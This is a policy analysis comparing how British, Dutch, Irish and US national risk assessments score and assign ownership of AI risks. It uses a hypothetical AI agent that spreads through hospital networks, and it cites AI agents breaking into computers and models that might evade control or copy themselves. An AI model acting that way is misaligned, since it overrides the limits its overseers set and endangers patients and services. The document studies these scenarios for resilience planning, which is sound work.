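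The method allows more than one scenario for a risk if the impacts or the plans needed differ substantially. In 2023, for example, a failure of the national electricity system scored 5 for impact and a regional failure scored 3. The health department could likewise submit two versions of its emergency if the experts find both plausible.

### Likelihood without a record

The 2026 register uses five likelihood bands:

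| Score | Chance of the scenario in the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

The top band starts as low as 25% because even the most likely of these emergencies are fairly improbable. Each boundary is about five times the one below it, so that risks with very different probabilities fit on the same chart.

For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate the chance from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they combine intent, capability and vulnerability into a percentage. They have little evidence for applying either method to the hospital agent. Past break-ins by AI agents show that something similar can happen, but a few incidents involving older models are weak evidence of how often new ones will do it.

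The Lords committee warned that the uncertainty about a likelihood can span at least a factor of ten. If experts put the chance of the hospital emergency anywhere between 0.6% and 6%, its score could be 2, 3 or 4. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that every score has a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that might change the result. In the register, lines extending from each risk's dot show the uncertainty, but they disappear when an official copies the scores into a ranked list. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that decision-makers shouldn't judge how much attention a risk deserves directly from the matrix.

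### A risk that doubles every year

The assessment period, five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious risks, matters most when a risk is growing. If *p*₁ is the chance in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second and so on, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't estimate any real AI risk. One risk has a 0.2% chance of occurring each year. The other also starts at 0.2%, but its chance doubles annually, reaching 3.2% in the fifth year. Each figure is assumed to be the chance that the event happens that year if it hasn't happened already.

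| Yearly chance | Over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.2% | About 1.0%, just inside band 2 | About 0.4%, band 2 |
| Doubles each year from 0.2% | About 6.1%, band 4 | About 0.6%, band 2 |

The growing risk and the steady one get the same score over two years, but the growing one scores two bands higher over five. A planner who sees only the two-year scores can't tell which of them is about to become serious.

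The five-year window helps only if assessors account for the growth. If they assume the likelihood will stay at this year's 0.2%, they will put the growing risk in band 2 as well. This mistake is easy to make when a method relies on past data wherever possible.

Repeating the two-year calculation would eventually reveal the growth. Assessors would get about 2.4%, which is band 3, after two years and about 9.4%, which is band 4, after four. But by then, much of the time to prepare has gone. A short window also has a fair argument in its favour. Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the Lords committee that a shorter period allows a more nuanced account of a risk, since uncertainty about its direction increases with time. That uncertainty applies to AI, where nobody knows whether a risk that doubled this year will double again.

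Vallance disagreed, saying that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Researchers on a digital identity programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed that assessors also examine the "velocity" of a risk, or how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely. This would be a good addition for AI, because the two-year score in the example leaves out velocity. The government has since lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards, which was also two years in 2021, but it hasn't added a velocity score.

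### An attack without an attacker

The hospital agent could therefore score 4 or 2 depending on whether the department calls it an accident or an attack. Experts can test what the agent can do and how well hospitals defend themselves, but scoring it as an attack would be difficult because they would also have to decide what counts as intent. If they look for a person who wants to harm patients, they will find none and give a very low score. If they treat the agent's own goal as intent, they have to predict what goals future models will pursue, which is a research problem the method wasn't designed for.

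Treating the agent as an accident seems better, because nobody intended the harm and the five-year window is long enough for growth to show. Cyber specialists could still assess the agent's capability and the hospitals' weaknesses to estimate the likelihood. The register's categories are flexible enough for this, since in 2023 it listed a "malicious drone incident" under accidents and systems failures.

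If a criminal sends the agent into the hospitals, the risk is plainly malicious, and the department would need a separate likelihood for it. Hospitals might not know for weeks whether someone had sent it deliberately, so they would need much the same response plan in both cases. Vallance warned that calculating malicious and other likelihoods differently could produce "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". This could affect AI emergencies more than most, because the same damage might occur with or without malicious intent.

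### Impact and the top band

Assessors consider a risk's impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The 2023 method scored each of these seven dimensions from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. Behavioural impact includes public outrage as well as changes in what people do.

Averaging the seven scores can hide a severe consequence. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Lords committee that the average used at the time was not meaningful. If an AI failure scored 5 for essential services and 1 on each of the other six dimensions, the average would be 11/7, or about 1.6, which would make a national breakdown of services look minor. The 2026 guide instead says that the most severe consequences drive the score. That largely answers Beddington's objection,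 but the guide gives no formula, so it's unclear whether a single 5 is enough for an overall score of 5.

A remaining problem is that scores are capped at 5. On the 2023 scale, a risk gets a 5 for fatalities if it causes more than 1,000 deaths, and a 5 for economic cost if that cost is in the tens of billions of pounds. An AI-assisted attack that killed 2,000 people would therefore get the same score for deaths as one that killed 20 million.

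The first four fatality bands end at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each limit five times the previous one. If the scale continued in this way, COVID-19 would be in band 8, based on the 166,730 UK deaths that the Lords committee reported up to November 2021, and the death of everyone in the country would be in band 11. Band 5 has no upper limit, so it covers the range that would otherwise be split into seven bands.

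Capping the impact score at 5 matters less for emergency planning than for prevention. If 20,000 people are dying, local services are probably already using everything they have, and a higher score wouldn't give them more resources. For prevention, a government has to decide how much to spend to make a disaster less likely. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, told the committee that some very unlikely risks have an impact too large for the country to ignore. The matrix can't show which risks those are, because two risks with the same likelihood and a 5 for impact look equally urgent even if one could kill ten thousand times as many people.

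### Criticism and reform

Academic criticism of the method predates COVID-19. The article *The flawed promise of National Security Risk Assessment* draws nine lessons from the British approach, building on evidence its author gave to two parliamentary committees after the 2015 defence review. In 2021 the Lords committee went further, concluding that the assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, coped badly with long-term ones and could give false confidence about priorities.

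Several researchers who gave evidence to the committee wanted to rely less on likelihood. Kristen MacAskill suggested comparing a risk's impact with the country's capability to respond. For the hospital agent, officials would ask how long hospitals could work without their systems and whether anyone could cut the agent off. They could test both in an exercise without agreeing on the chance of an emergency. But they couldn't use the answers to prioritise between the hospital agent and an equally harmful risk that is a hundred times more likely, so this approach works better alongside likelihood than in place of it.

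Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, classifies risks by nine properties, including uncertainty, how long the damage persists and whether it is reversible. He named his classes after figures from Greek mythology, and one of them, "Pandora's box", covers risks whose likelihood and impact are uncertain and whose damage would be irreversible, persistent and widespread. Loss of control over AI seems to fit this class. The British method considers duration but has no separate score for reversibility, which is the main difference between an AI system that officials can switch off once it causes harm and one that they can't.

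David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and Alexandra Freeman proposed starting from the consequences of emergencies, because many different causes lead to similar effects. The government already does this in part by using the register's entries to plan for common consequences such as power cuts and mass casualties. The approach makes sense for hospitals and fire services, but if the government applied it more strictly, an AI emergency would be even less likely to get its own entry, because most of its effects would already be on the list.

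The committee also criticised the assessment for treating risks one at a time. Jim Hall, an Oxford infrastructure researcher, described tests in which 40% of the electricity failures led to failures in other infrastructure. AI could connect services in a similar way if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model and it failed in all of them at once. These failures would share a cause, so their separate likelihoods would be a poor guide to the chance of all three happening together. Under the older internal guidance, departments were asked to identify linked and compound risks, but only single events were scored.

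A more technical review also covered interdependence. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned engineers to examine the method behind its 2019 assessment, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. The resulting report, *Building resilience*, treats risk as an engineer would, by working out what could go wrong in a system and then adding layers of protection. The Royal Academy of Engineering (2023) recommended engineering techniques for designing scenarios and exploring how risks depend on one another. This approach would suit the hospital agent, because engineers can trace which systems it could reach even if nobody knows how likely it is to try to reach them.

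The government took much of this advice. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a member of the committee telling the House of Lords in January 2023 that ministers had accepted all but two of its recommendations. Later that year, the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) reported that the engineers' findings had also informed the new assessment and register. The 2023 edition introduced the longer window for accidents and natural hazards, a measure of disruption to government services, and far more public detail. The likelihood bands also became narrower. Each step up the scale now means about a fivefold increase in likelihood, down from tenfold in the 2019 assessment, so a growing risk's score should change sooner.

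One change made AI less visible in the register. The government moved chronic risks out of the assessment so that emergency planners could concentrate on events. The committee had complained that the system neglected long-term risks, and a separate process could give them more attention. But risks in that process aren't plotted on the matrix, so ministers can't use it to compare them with a flood or a pandemic.

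Progress on connected risks has been slower. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that policymakers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026). By then the House of Lords had appointed another committee, on national resilience, whose remit covers connections between risks across sectors, countries and time periods (Hazards Forum, 2026). Encouraging policymakers to identify a link is weaker than requiring them to score it, so an official could record that hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same AI model without anyone being responsible for estimating the chance that it fails in all of them on the same day.

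## Where the United Kingdom has put AI in its registers

The British government has classed AI as a chronic risk since adding it to the National Risk Register in 2023. The register's matrix covers only acute risks, so AI has no likelihood or impact score there. A minister told Parliament in 2026 that the science department has scenarios for losing control of AI, but they are in a separate register that the government doesn't appear to have published.

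### Brief mentions in 2023 and 2025

The 2023 register was the first to feature AI, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The government described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute" and mentioned harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. Both usually build up over time, so it isn't clear which acute implications it had in mind.

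CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security* quotes much of the passage and finds no detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. The government instead listed the then-upcoming safety summit, the 2021 National AI Strategy, and a white paper in which it promised a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. The science department's register may have begun in that function.

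Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council. Three years later, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, Jones presented the updated register to Parliament.

The 2025 edition again described AI as a chronic risk. Its contents list shows two pages on chronic risks at the end of the chapter on method, two chapters before the summaries of individual emergencies. A hospital manager who turned straight to those summaries would have missed the section on chronic risks.

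### The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025

The Chronic Risks Analysis, published on 8 July 2025, covers AI more fully. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science considered the register's probabilistic method less effective for systemic risks that last for years, so they developed another. Staff first gathered literature and had officials and academics challenge it. To look ahead, they used existing government scenarios and held workshops on subjects those scenarios didn't cover. They then mapped which risks, including the acute risks in the register, were most likely to affect one another.

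The method produces no scores. Government and outside experts helped choose the 26 risks. One of them, end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because the analysis is still under review. The four-page AI entry focuses on frontier AI but notes that many of the risks also apply to other systems.

According to the entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would mean an eightfold to sixteenfold increase in a year. The figure comes from a 2023 review. The entry's evidence is rather old for an assessment of the newest models. Half of its 14 references date from 2023, and the four from 2025 are all government publications.

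The harms it lists include biased decisions, corrupted training data, breaches of privacy and copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material and higher energy use. Automation could also put people out of work and reduce tax revenue. In the short term, the authors expect AI-made disinformation to increase mistrust, especially among people who have lost their jobs. They also expect easily available models to help less skilled attackers. For the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race will make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

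A diagram connects AI to five other chronic risks and two acute ones. Both acute risks involve a human attacker. One is a cyber attack, and the other is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with a note that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon.

The entry doesn't mention loss of control. It includes a related warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but it doesn't describe what might happen then. It also doesn't mention AI agents, which is surprising because the Government Office for Science had already published scenarios in which agents hijack other people's computers, and the analysis drew on existing government scenarios.

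A possible explanation is that loss of control didn't fit the definition of a chronic risk. The analysis covers problems that do damage gradually, while an AI system that escapes its operators' control seems more like an emergency. The register covers emergencies, but its editors class AI as a chronic risk, so each team could reasonably have thought the subject belonged to the other.

The analysis also suggests an exercise in which organisations combine several chronic risks. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and firms can't hire enough specialists to defend themselves. A firm could use the same exercise to imagine one of its own AI agents deleting its customer records, but nothing in the AI entry would prompt it to.

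### New digital risks in 2026

The 2026 register has seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the Cabinet Office links to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three have a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a moderate impact. In the water scenario, malware leaves a company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery could take months.

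AI may have contributed to these scores, but there is no separate figure for its contribution. A reader can't tell whether the chance of the water attack would be 4% without AI or almost the same as it is now. This makes little difference to a water company that needs a backup supply, but it matters more to a minister deciding whether restricting access to certain AI models would make the attack less likely.

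Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which followed a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. The scenario includes the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. The matrix in the UK government's guide to the register places it at 4 out of 5 for impact and 5 to 25% for likelihood.

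This entry is probably the closest to an AI accident, because it doesn't need an attacker. A defective update to a widely used AI model could stop many of the same services. But staff who prepare for an outage expect to restore a system that has stopped working. If an AI agent keeps working and does damage, they first have to stop it.

The guide groups the most significant risks under twelve headings and examines six examples in more detail, but neither list includes an AI emergency. According to the guide, the government continues to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register.

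The guide also requires the departments that own acute risks to provide evidence, at every update, of how the risks in the Chronic Risks Analysis, including AI, contribute to their emergencies and make them worse. The department responsible for water therefore can't leave AI entirely to the science department. The guide doesn't specify whether this evidence has to change a score, or whether anyone outside government will see it.

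### The science department's register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, but didn't say whether it would include these scenarios. He pointed to AI's status as a chronic risk and to the Chronic Risks Analysis. He also wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has an AI risk register that covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", from national security and defence to the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

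Jarvis's answer shows that the government takes the possibility seriously enough to write scenarios about it. It also means that the Chronic Risks Analysis, which Jarvis mentioned in the answer, leaves out a risk that another part of government has described.

Very little else about the science department's register is public. There seems to be no published list of its risks, or information on whether they are scored, how often staff update the register or which department would respond to each emergency. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed scenario could show an attacker where the country is vulnerable. But the government handles the same problem in the National Risk Register by describing terrorist and cyber attacks in general terms and keeping more sensitive material in the classified assessment.

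The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service and a central AI risk team in the science department. The team can then decide which risks need closer study, and the logs might supply some of the register's material. But the toolkit covers AI that departments use themselves, such as a system that decides who can get a service, so the logs would contain little about a model that escapes from a company's test environment.

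Two further answers from Narayan on 5 March add little. Asked about the mechanisms for coordinating preparations across government for loss of control, he wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously, that the AI Security Institute was studying how models might evade human control, and that it was helping to distribute up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He didn't name a committee, a plan or a lead department. In the other answer, about the government's assessment of the risks of advanced AI, he didn't mention the AI risk register.

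Research of this kind could prevent an accident, but it doesn't provide instructions for responding to one. The register may contain such instructions, though neither minister claimed that it did. The register's current owner is also uncertain. Documents deposited with the UK Parliament (2026) in November came from a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that the government has merged or reorganised the science department.

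### AI under the four coverage questions

The table applies the four questions to what the government has made public.

| AI risk | Named | Described | Scored | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing frontier capabilities | Yes, in the chronic-risk entry on AI | As a trend with possible effects, but without an emergency to plan for | No | The entry names no lead department |
| Loss of control | Only in ministers' answers | In the science department's unpublished scenarios | Not publicly | The science department kept the scenarios, but no minister has named a lead for an emergency |
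| Large-scale misuse | Only under other titles, such as cyber attack | Yes, for particular attacks | Yes, without a separate figure for AI | Yes, by the departments responsible for those attacks |

Frontier capabilities are a driver of risk, so it would be unfair to expect a score for them. The missing score in the second row matters more, because loss of control is the risk most likely to need its own emergency plan. Officials may have scored it in secret, but local resilience forums and companies that rely on the public documents would still have nothing to use in their own plans.

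### Chronic, acute or both

Listing AI as a chronic risk has advantages. AI could affect hospitals, banks, elections and water supplies in different ways, and the departments that deal with them every day are best placed to understand how. If AI had a single acute entry, those departments might leave the whole subject to whoever owned that entry. A separate entry for AI-assisted hacking could also mean counting the same attack twice, under AI and under cyber attacks.

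This approach also suits planning for common consequences. If a faulty AI agent that runs a water company's pumps cuts the supply to a city, the department that is responsible for "water infrastructure failure" already has a plan for tankers and bottled water, and would gain little from a separate plan for failures caused by AI.

Now suppose the same model runs pumps at five companies and schedules staff in twenty hospitals, and starts to fail in all of them. The water and health departments can each manage the shortages in their own sector. Someone also has to find the common cause, contact the developer, and decide whether the hospitals should switch off a system that still partly works. The rule about chronic risks doesn't assign this job to anyone, because it applies only to the owners of emergencies already in the register.

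Another weakness of the rule is that departments have to consider AI as the Chronic Risks Analysis presents it, and that analysis's AI entry doesn't mention loss of control. A conscientious official could work through the entry, add a paragraph on AI-assisted hackers, and never consider what would happen if an AI system caused the damage without an attacker.

Supporters of an acute entry can also note that the government already lists other subjects as both chronic and acute risks. Climate change is a chronic risk, and floods and heatwaves are acute ones. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers terrorism and cyber security as long-term changes, while the register has entries for particular terrorist and cyber attacks. The diagram in the AI entry shows two acute counterparts to AI, both of them attacks by people. An entry for an accidental AI emergency would add accidents to these, and AI could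 stay on the list of chronic risks.

A common objection is that nobody can sensibly quantify such an event. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control describes its likelihood and impact as uncertain. It also quotes Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who in October 2025 described autonomous systems that may evade human control as a potential future risk. He stressed that he wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Potential future risks are awkward to include in a register that looks only two to five years ahead.

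But the government accepts a lot of uncertainty about other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that estimates for a digital resilience failure range from 1% to over 25% for likelihood, and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. The comparison isn't perfect, because assessors could study a real case, the 2024 outage. By autumn 2026, though, they could also study the break-ins by AI agents.

According to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), 64 experts in AI and governance also used the British method to assess five threats to Australia, including unreliable actions by AI agents, and found existing safeguards inadequate. The study shows that experts can apply the method to AI, but their estimates could still be badly wrong, and a British panel might well produce different ones.

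The government has meanwhile started work on incident response, which an acute entry would require. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) reports that Narayan, in a speech in October 2026, promised "robust ways for government to respond to agentic AI incidents", including how to contain them and support the people affected. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are involved. The pairing is sensible because the Centre has expertise in dealing with intrusions and the Institute in how AI models behave.

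This work could produce a good response plan without a new entry in the register, but it couldn't show ministers how the risk compares with a pandemic or a power cut, or make a department review the risk at every update. The plan would depend on early warning. The government is considering whether organisations should have to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services. In that case, officials might first hear about a runaway agent from a hospital whose systems it had entered, even if the developer had noticed days earlier.

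The case for using both headings is therefore stronger than for either alone, provided that the acute entry describes a particular accident and not AI in general. Such an entry would take time to write and agree. Adding loss of control to the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis would be a quicker improvement, because every department that owns an acute risk would then have to consider it at the next update.

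## How other governments' risk assessments treat AI

The Dutch and Irish governments, like the British one, name AI in separate documents from the ones where they score emergencies. In 2022 the US Congress instead ordered an assessment of dangers to human civilisation as a whole, and the researchers examined AI alongside nuclear war and severe pandemics.

### Four assessments compared

The Dutch assessment is the most similar to Britain's register. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* contains more than 60 scenarios under nine themes, which range from infectious diseases to cyber threats. It is the work of the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), whose seven core organisations include the public health institute and both intelligence services.

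Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, as the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* explains. One, from the department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister), lists strategic risks to inform public debate. The other, from the Department of Defence, assesses emergencies that may need national coordination and scores the familiar ones for probability and impact. The latest version of the Taoiseach's list, the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024), has an entry on "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies".

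The American assessment, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024, has a much higher threshold. It covers only global catastrophic risks, which could seriously set back civilisation worldwide, and existential risks, which could cause human extinction.

| | Netherlands | Ireland, strategic risks | Ireland, emergencies | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022, plus two analyses from 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
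| Number of risks | Over 60 scenarios | 24 | 22 | 6 |
| Time span | "The years ahead" | Short, medium and long term | New edition every three years; medium- and long-term risks listed as emerging | 30 years |
| Where AI appears | A 2024 technology review and a 2024 analysis of AI and national security | One of five technological risks | Not among the top four risks | One of six threats and hazards |
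| Named | Not as one of the nine themes; yes in the 2024 analyses | Yes, with other advanced technologies | Not in the top four | Yes |
| Described | Effects on six national interests | Effects on jobs and politics, in the 2023 edition | No full scenario for emerging risks | Several routes to a global catastrophe |
| Scored | Not in the 2024 AI analysis | Not in the published list | Not while a risk counts as emerging | Overall risk from all six judged to be rising |
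| Owned | Three ministers presented the AI analysis | No department named in the published list | Lead departments for recognised emergencies | Two officials coordinate the assessment |

A "yes" in this table can mean different things. Ireland and the United States both name AI, but Ireland does so to start a discussion about the country's future, while the United States does so to examine whether AI could contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

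### The Netherlands: scores from before ChatGPT

Dutch experts scored the scenarios in January and February 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it isn't surprising that AI was not one of the nine themes. The assessment is still in use. The Dutch government's current international security strategy, the *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030*, keeps the 2022 assessment as part of the framework for the whole government. In July 2026 RIVM, the public health institute that houses the network's secretariat, listed no later full edition among its English publications.

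The method itself could handle an AI accident, because the experts rated both deliberate and accidental threats on the same five-point scales for likelihood and impact. In Britain, classifying a risk as an accident or an attack determines how far ahead assessors look. That classification should matter less if the Dutch health ministry proposed the hospital agent, the AI system that spreads through hospital networks without instructions.

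The Dutch method measures impact by 18 criteria, grouped under six national security interests. One criterion is damage to the integrity of the digital space. An AI agent that spread through government networks without hurting anyone could score on that criterion alone. If it reached hospitals, other criteria would also apply, such as deaths and disruption of daily life.

ANV also ranks the threats by likelihood, by impact, and by both combined. Flooding from the sea and a pandemic like COVID-19 have the greatest impact, whereas wildfires and flu epidemics are among the most likely emergencies. ANV advises society to prepare for the likely threats, and says the obvious choice for those with the greatest impact is to make them less likely. The separate impact ranking is useful for AI because a catastrophic but very unlikely failure would appear near the top, even if a planner with only the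 combined ranking might never look at it.

AI might fit even better among the assessment's four overarching topics, which affect many risks at once: climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society and hybrid threats, in which states combine tools such as disinformation and cyber attacks. Climate change is included because it makes several emergencies more likely and more severe. AI could join it as a driver in the next edition, and specific AI failures could still have scored scenarios under the existing themes.

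### Dutch analyses of AI in 2024

ANV's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* partly filled the gap two years later. It updates the picture for each theme and adds chapters on seven technologies, starting with AI. It concludes that climate change is increasing the likelihood and impact of floods, wildfires and extreme weather, but it is much less definite about how AI affects the risk of infectious disease. AI could help laboratories analyse the DNA of possible pathogens very quickly. It might also make it easier for people with bad intentions to find information on harmful agents and how to produce them, though they would still need money, equipment and materials.

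The analysts therefore left the overall threat from infectious disease largely unchanged. That was defensible in 2024, since information is only one of the things an attacker needs. But listing the other obstacles doesn't show how much protection they provide. To turn this passage into a score, an assessor would have to ask which groups already have the equipment and lack only the knowledge, because AI would help them most.

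The robotics chapter of ANV's *Dutch National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (English edition, 2025) discusses whether people can still control increasingly autonomous systems, mainly weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Western governments want meaningful human control over such weapons, but adversaries may follow other rules. According to the chapter, human operators still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine. A software agent in a hospital network raises a similar control problem without any weapon or enemy, and a defence ministry might not consider that problem its responsibility.

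The most direct Dutch statement on AI is *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, published in December 2024 by the civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV). The agencies expected AI to strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands, because it makes sabotage, hacking, disinformation and theft easier, faster and cheaper. They saw the danger in particular applications and the intentions of the people who use them, not in the technology itself.

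The three organisations compared AI with electricity, which is usually part of another product or service and has changed the whole of society. The comparison helps to explain why AI has no score. Risk assessors score specific events such as a blackout, rather than electricity itself. The equivalent for AI would be a specific failure, such as a widely used model giving hospitals the wrong medicine doses for a week. The organisations came close to this when they warned that careless use of AI could unintentionally harm national security and might lead to the breakdown of vital services. They didn't estimate the likelihood or impact of such a breakdown. Their stated aim was to describe how AI could threaten the six national interests, without determining how large the threat was.

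### The Dutch judgement on loss of control

AIVD, MIVD and NCTV reported that some experts feared AI might take control from people if they left more and more important decisions to it, or if AI systems tried to extend their own influence. Systems that could survive on their own, copy themselves and adapt would be harder to contain. No system could yet do all this, although recent research had shown that advanced models could perform some of the relevant tasks. The three organisations concluded that the chance of an effect on national security was very small for the time being.

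This official judgement is unusually explicit, which is to its credit because critics can examine it. But "very small" has no number or time period, so a reader can't tell whether it means one in a hundred over ten years or one in a million. It also leaves out impact. The Dutch spend heavily on sea defences because a flood would be so destructive, and the 2022 analysts recommended minimising the chance of threats with the greatest impact. A low probability alone is therefore not a reason to leave loss of control out of a Dutch assessment.

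The three organisations also seem more certain in their introduction than in their outlook. They first wrote that AI would certainly not mean the end of humanity, but later accepted that AI systems able to escape control could not be ruled out entirely. Both statements can be true, since a loss of control need not kill everyone, but the second gives little support for the certainty of the first. Some of their evidence was also old by then. They cited a 2021 report to the Dutch government and two magazine articles from 2023 for the claim that most experts doubted whether human-level AI would ever exist.

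The official view of misuse became firmer within a year. In December 2024 the services wrote that AI's influence on cyber attacks was not yet clearly visible. By December 2025, NCTV's *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025* (2025) listed as a main conclusion that generative AI makes it easier for attackers to work on a larger scale.

Dutch researchers have also paid more attention to AI agents. *Baseline and trajectory of AI*, a study by the international relations institute Clingendael, points out that systems which plan and act independently make AI less predictable. Clingendael belongs to the network that wrote the 2022 assessment, and its study uses the same six national security interests as the assessment. The network could therefore add agents to its next edition without a new framework.

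Responsibility is less clear. The Dutch justice minister sent the AI analysis to parliament on behalf of the interior and defence ministers as well as himself, according to the Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). The analysis also repeats a warning from the government's scientific council that AI is too broad for policymakers in one or a few ministries to manage. That is a good argument for involving many ministries in policy. In an emergency, however, somebody has to decide within hours whether hospitals should disconnect a system, and a letter on behalf of three ministers doesn't establish who would make that decision.

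### Ireland: two lists for two purposes

Ireland introduced its list of strategic risks after the 2008 financial crisis, partly to guard against groupthink. Officials from every department draft the list and review the literature, and the public then comments. The consultation for the 2024 edition lasted four weeks. The OECD compares the approach to that of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which Irish officials use to check that their list is complete.

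The list is therefore good at getting a subject into public discussion, and AI has been on it for some time. Hot Press's *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023) reported that the previous edition mentioned conspiracy theories, changes to jobs and political instability as possible effects of AI. Most of these are slow changes of the kind Britain calls chronic.

In 2024 the entry for AI also covered "other advanced technologies", and there were separate entries for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An AI-assisted cyber or biological attack could therefore belong under either of two headings. This overlap does little harm in a list meant for discussion, but it would matter more if officials tried to add up how much of the country's risk involved AI.

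The Department of Defence's assessment is the one that emergency planners use. Expert groups place familiar risks on a matrix of probability and impact. The four most important are a pandemic, a cyber attack, an infection resistant to antimicrobial drugs, and disruption to a critical supply chain. The assessment supports the departments that would lead the response to each emergency. Whether it can include an AI accident depends mainly on how officials treat emerging risks.

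They define emerging risks as those "not yet ready for full risk assessment" but likely to appear in the medium to long term. Each emerging risk gets a judgement about confidence and the conditions under which it might develop, rather than a score. Departments can report early warnings to a government task force on emergency planning, which the defence minister chairs. Once they have confirmed a risk, they recommend whether to move it into the full assessment, keep it as emerging, or drop it.

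The hospital agent could enter this system fairly easily, because the Irish health department could bring the first reports of such agents to the task force without inventing a likelihood. That is an advantage over a method that requires a number for a new risk almost at once. But the agent could then stay on the emerging list for years while hospitals install more AI.

The OECD gives two reasons why this might happen. One is that each expert group looks for emerging risks within its own field, so the groups may all miss a risk that crosses several fields. For the hospital agent, cyber specialists would look for an intruder, and health specialists would look for an outbreak or a staff shortage. Neither group would necessarily ask why the agent acted without instructions.

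The other reason is the mistaken assumption that an emerging risk must be distant. By autumn 2026 AI agents had already broken into organisations' computers, but assessors still had too few cases to estimate how often this would happen. Irish officials could give such a risk a wide likelihood range, say from very unlikely to likely, instead of a single score, and review it after each new incident.

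The system also depends on departments noticing early signs. A public servant told the OECD that horizon scanning was not yet an established practice across departments and agencies. But early warnings have become a standard item on the task force's agenda, following a research project with Dublin City University. This gives officials a regular opportunity to raise unusual findings about AI.

### Ireland's cyber assessments

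Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) has produced more specific work on AI. Its *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) examines systemic cyber threats to the state, its critical infrastructure and their suppliers. In a follow-up for public bodies, *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), the centre says the national assessment identified AI as a systemic risk.

The 2026 assessment draws on a literature review, a survey and interviews with public organisations. Most of the organisations planned to expand their use of AI within a year, and a significant number were considering agents. Few had any monitoring designed for AI, and many had trouble finding staff with the right skills. Respondents also worried about colleagues using AI tools without permission. A hospital in this position might give an agent access to its records before the hospital could reliably tell if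 the agent was misbehaving.

NCSC-IE describes AI agents as an emerging risk because they often have extensive access rights and can act on a large scale. It sees the main danger as people misusing or taking over an agent. A compromised agent could steal data, move to other systems and cause widespread disruption. The centre also warns that a badly designed AI system could make mistakes that force a public body to withdraw an essential service.

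These descriptions are detailed enough for an IT manager to act on, and they cover both attacks and ordinary malfunctions. They are less useful to a national emergency planner because they concern AI that a public body has chosen to install. The hospital would never have controlled an agent that came from a company's test environment. The centre's advice on access rights would still help limit the damage, but the hospital would also need to know who to call at the company.

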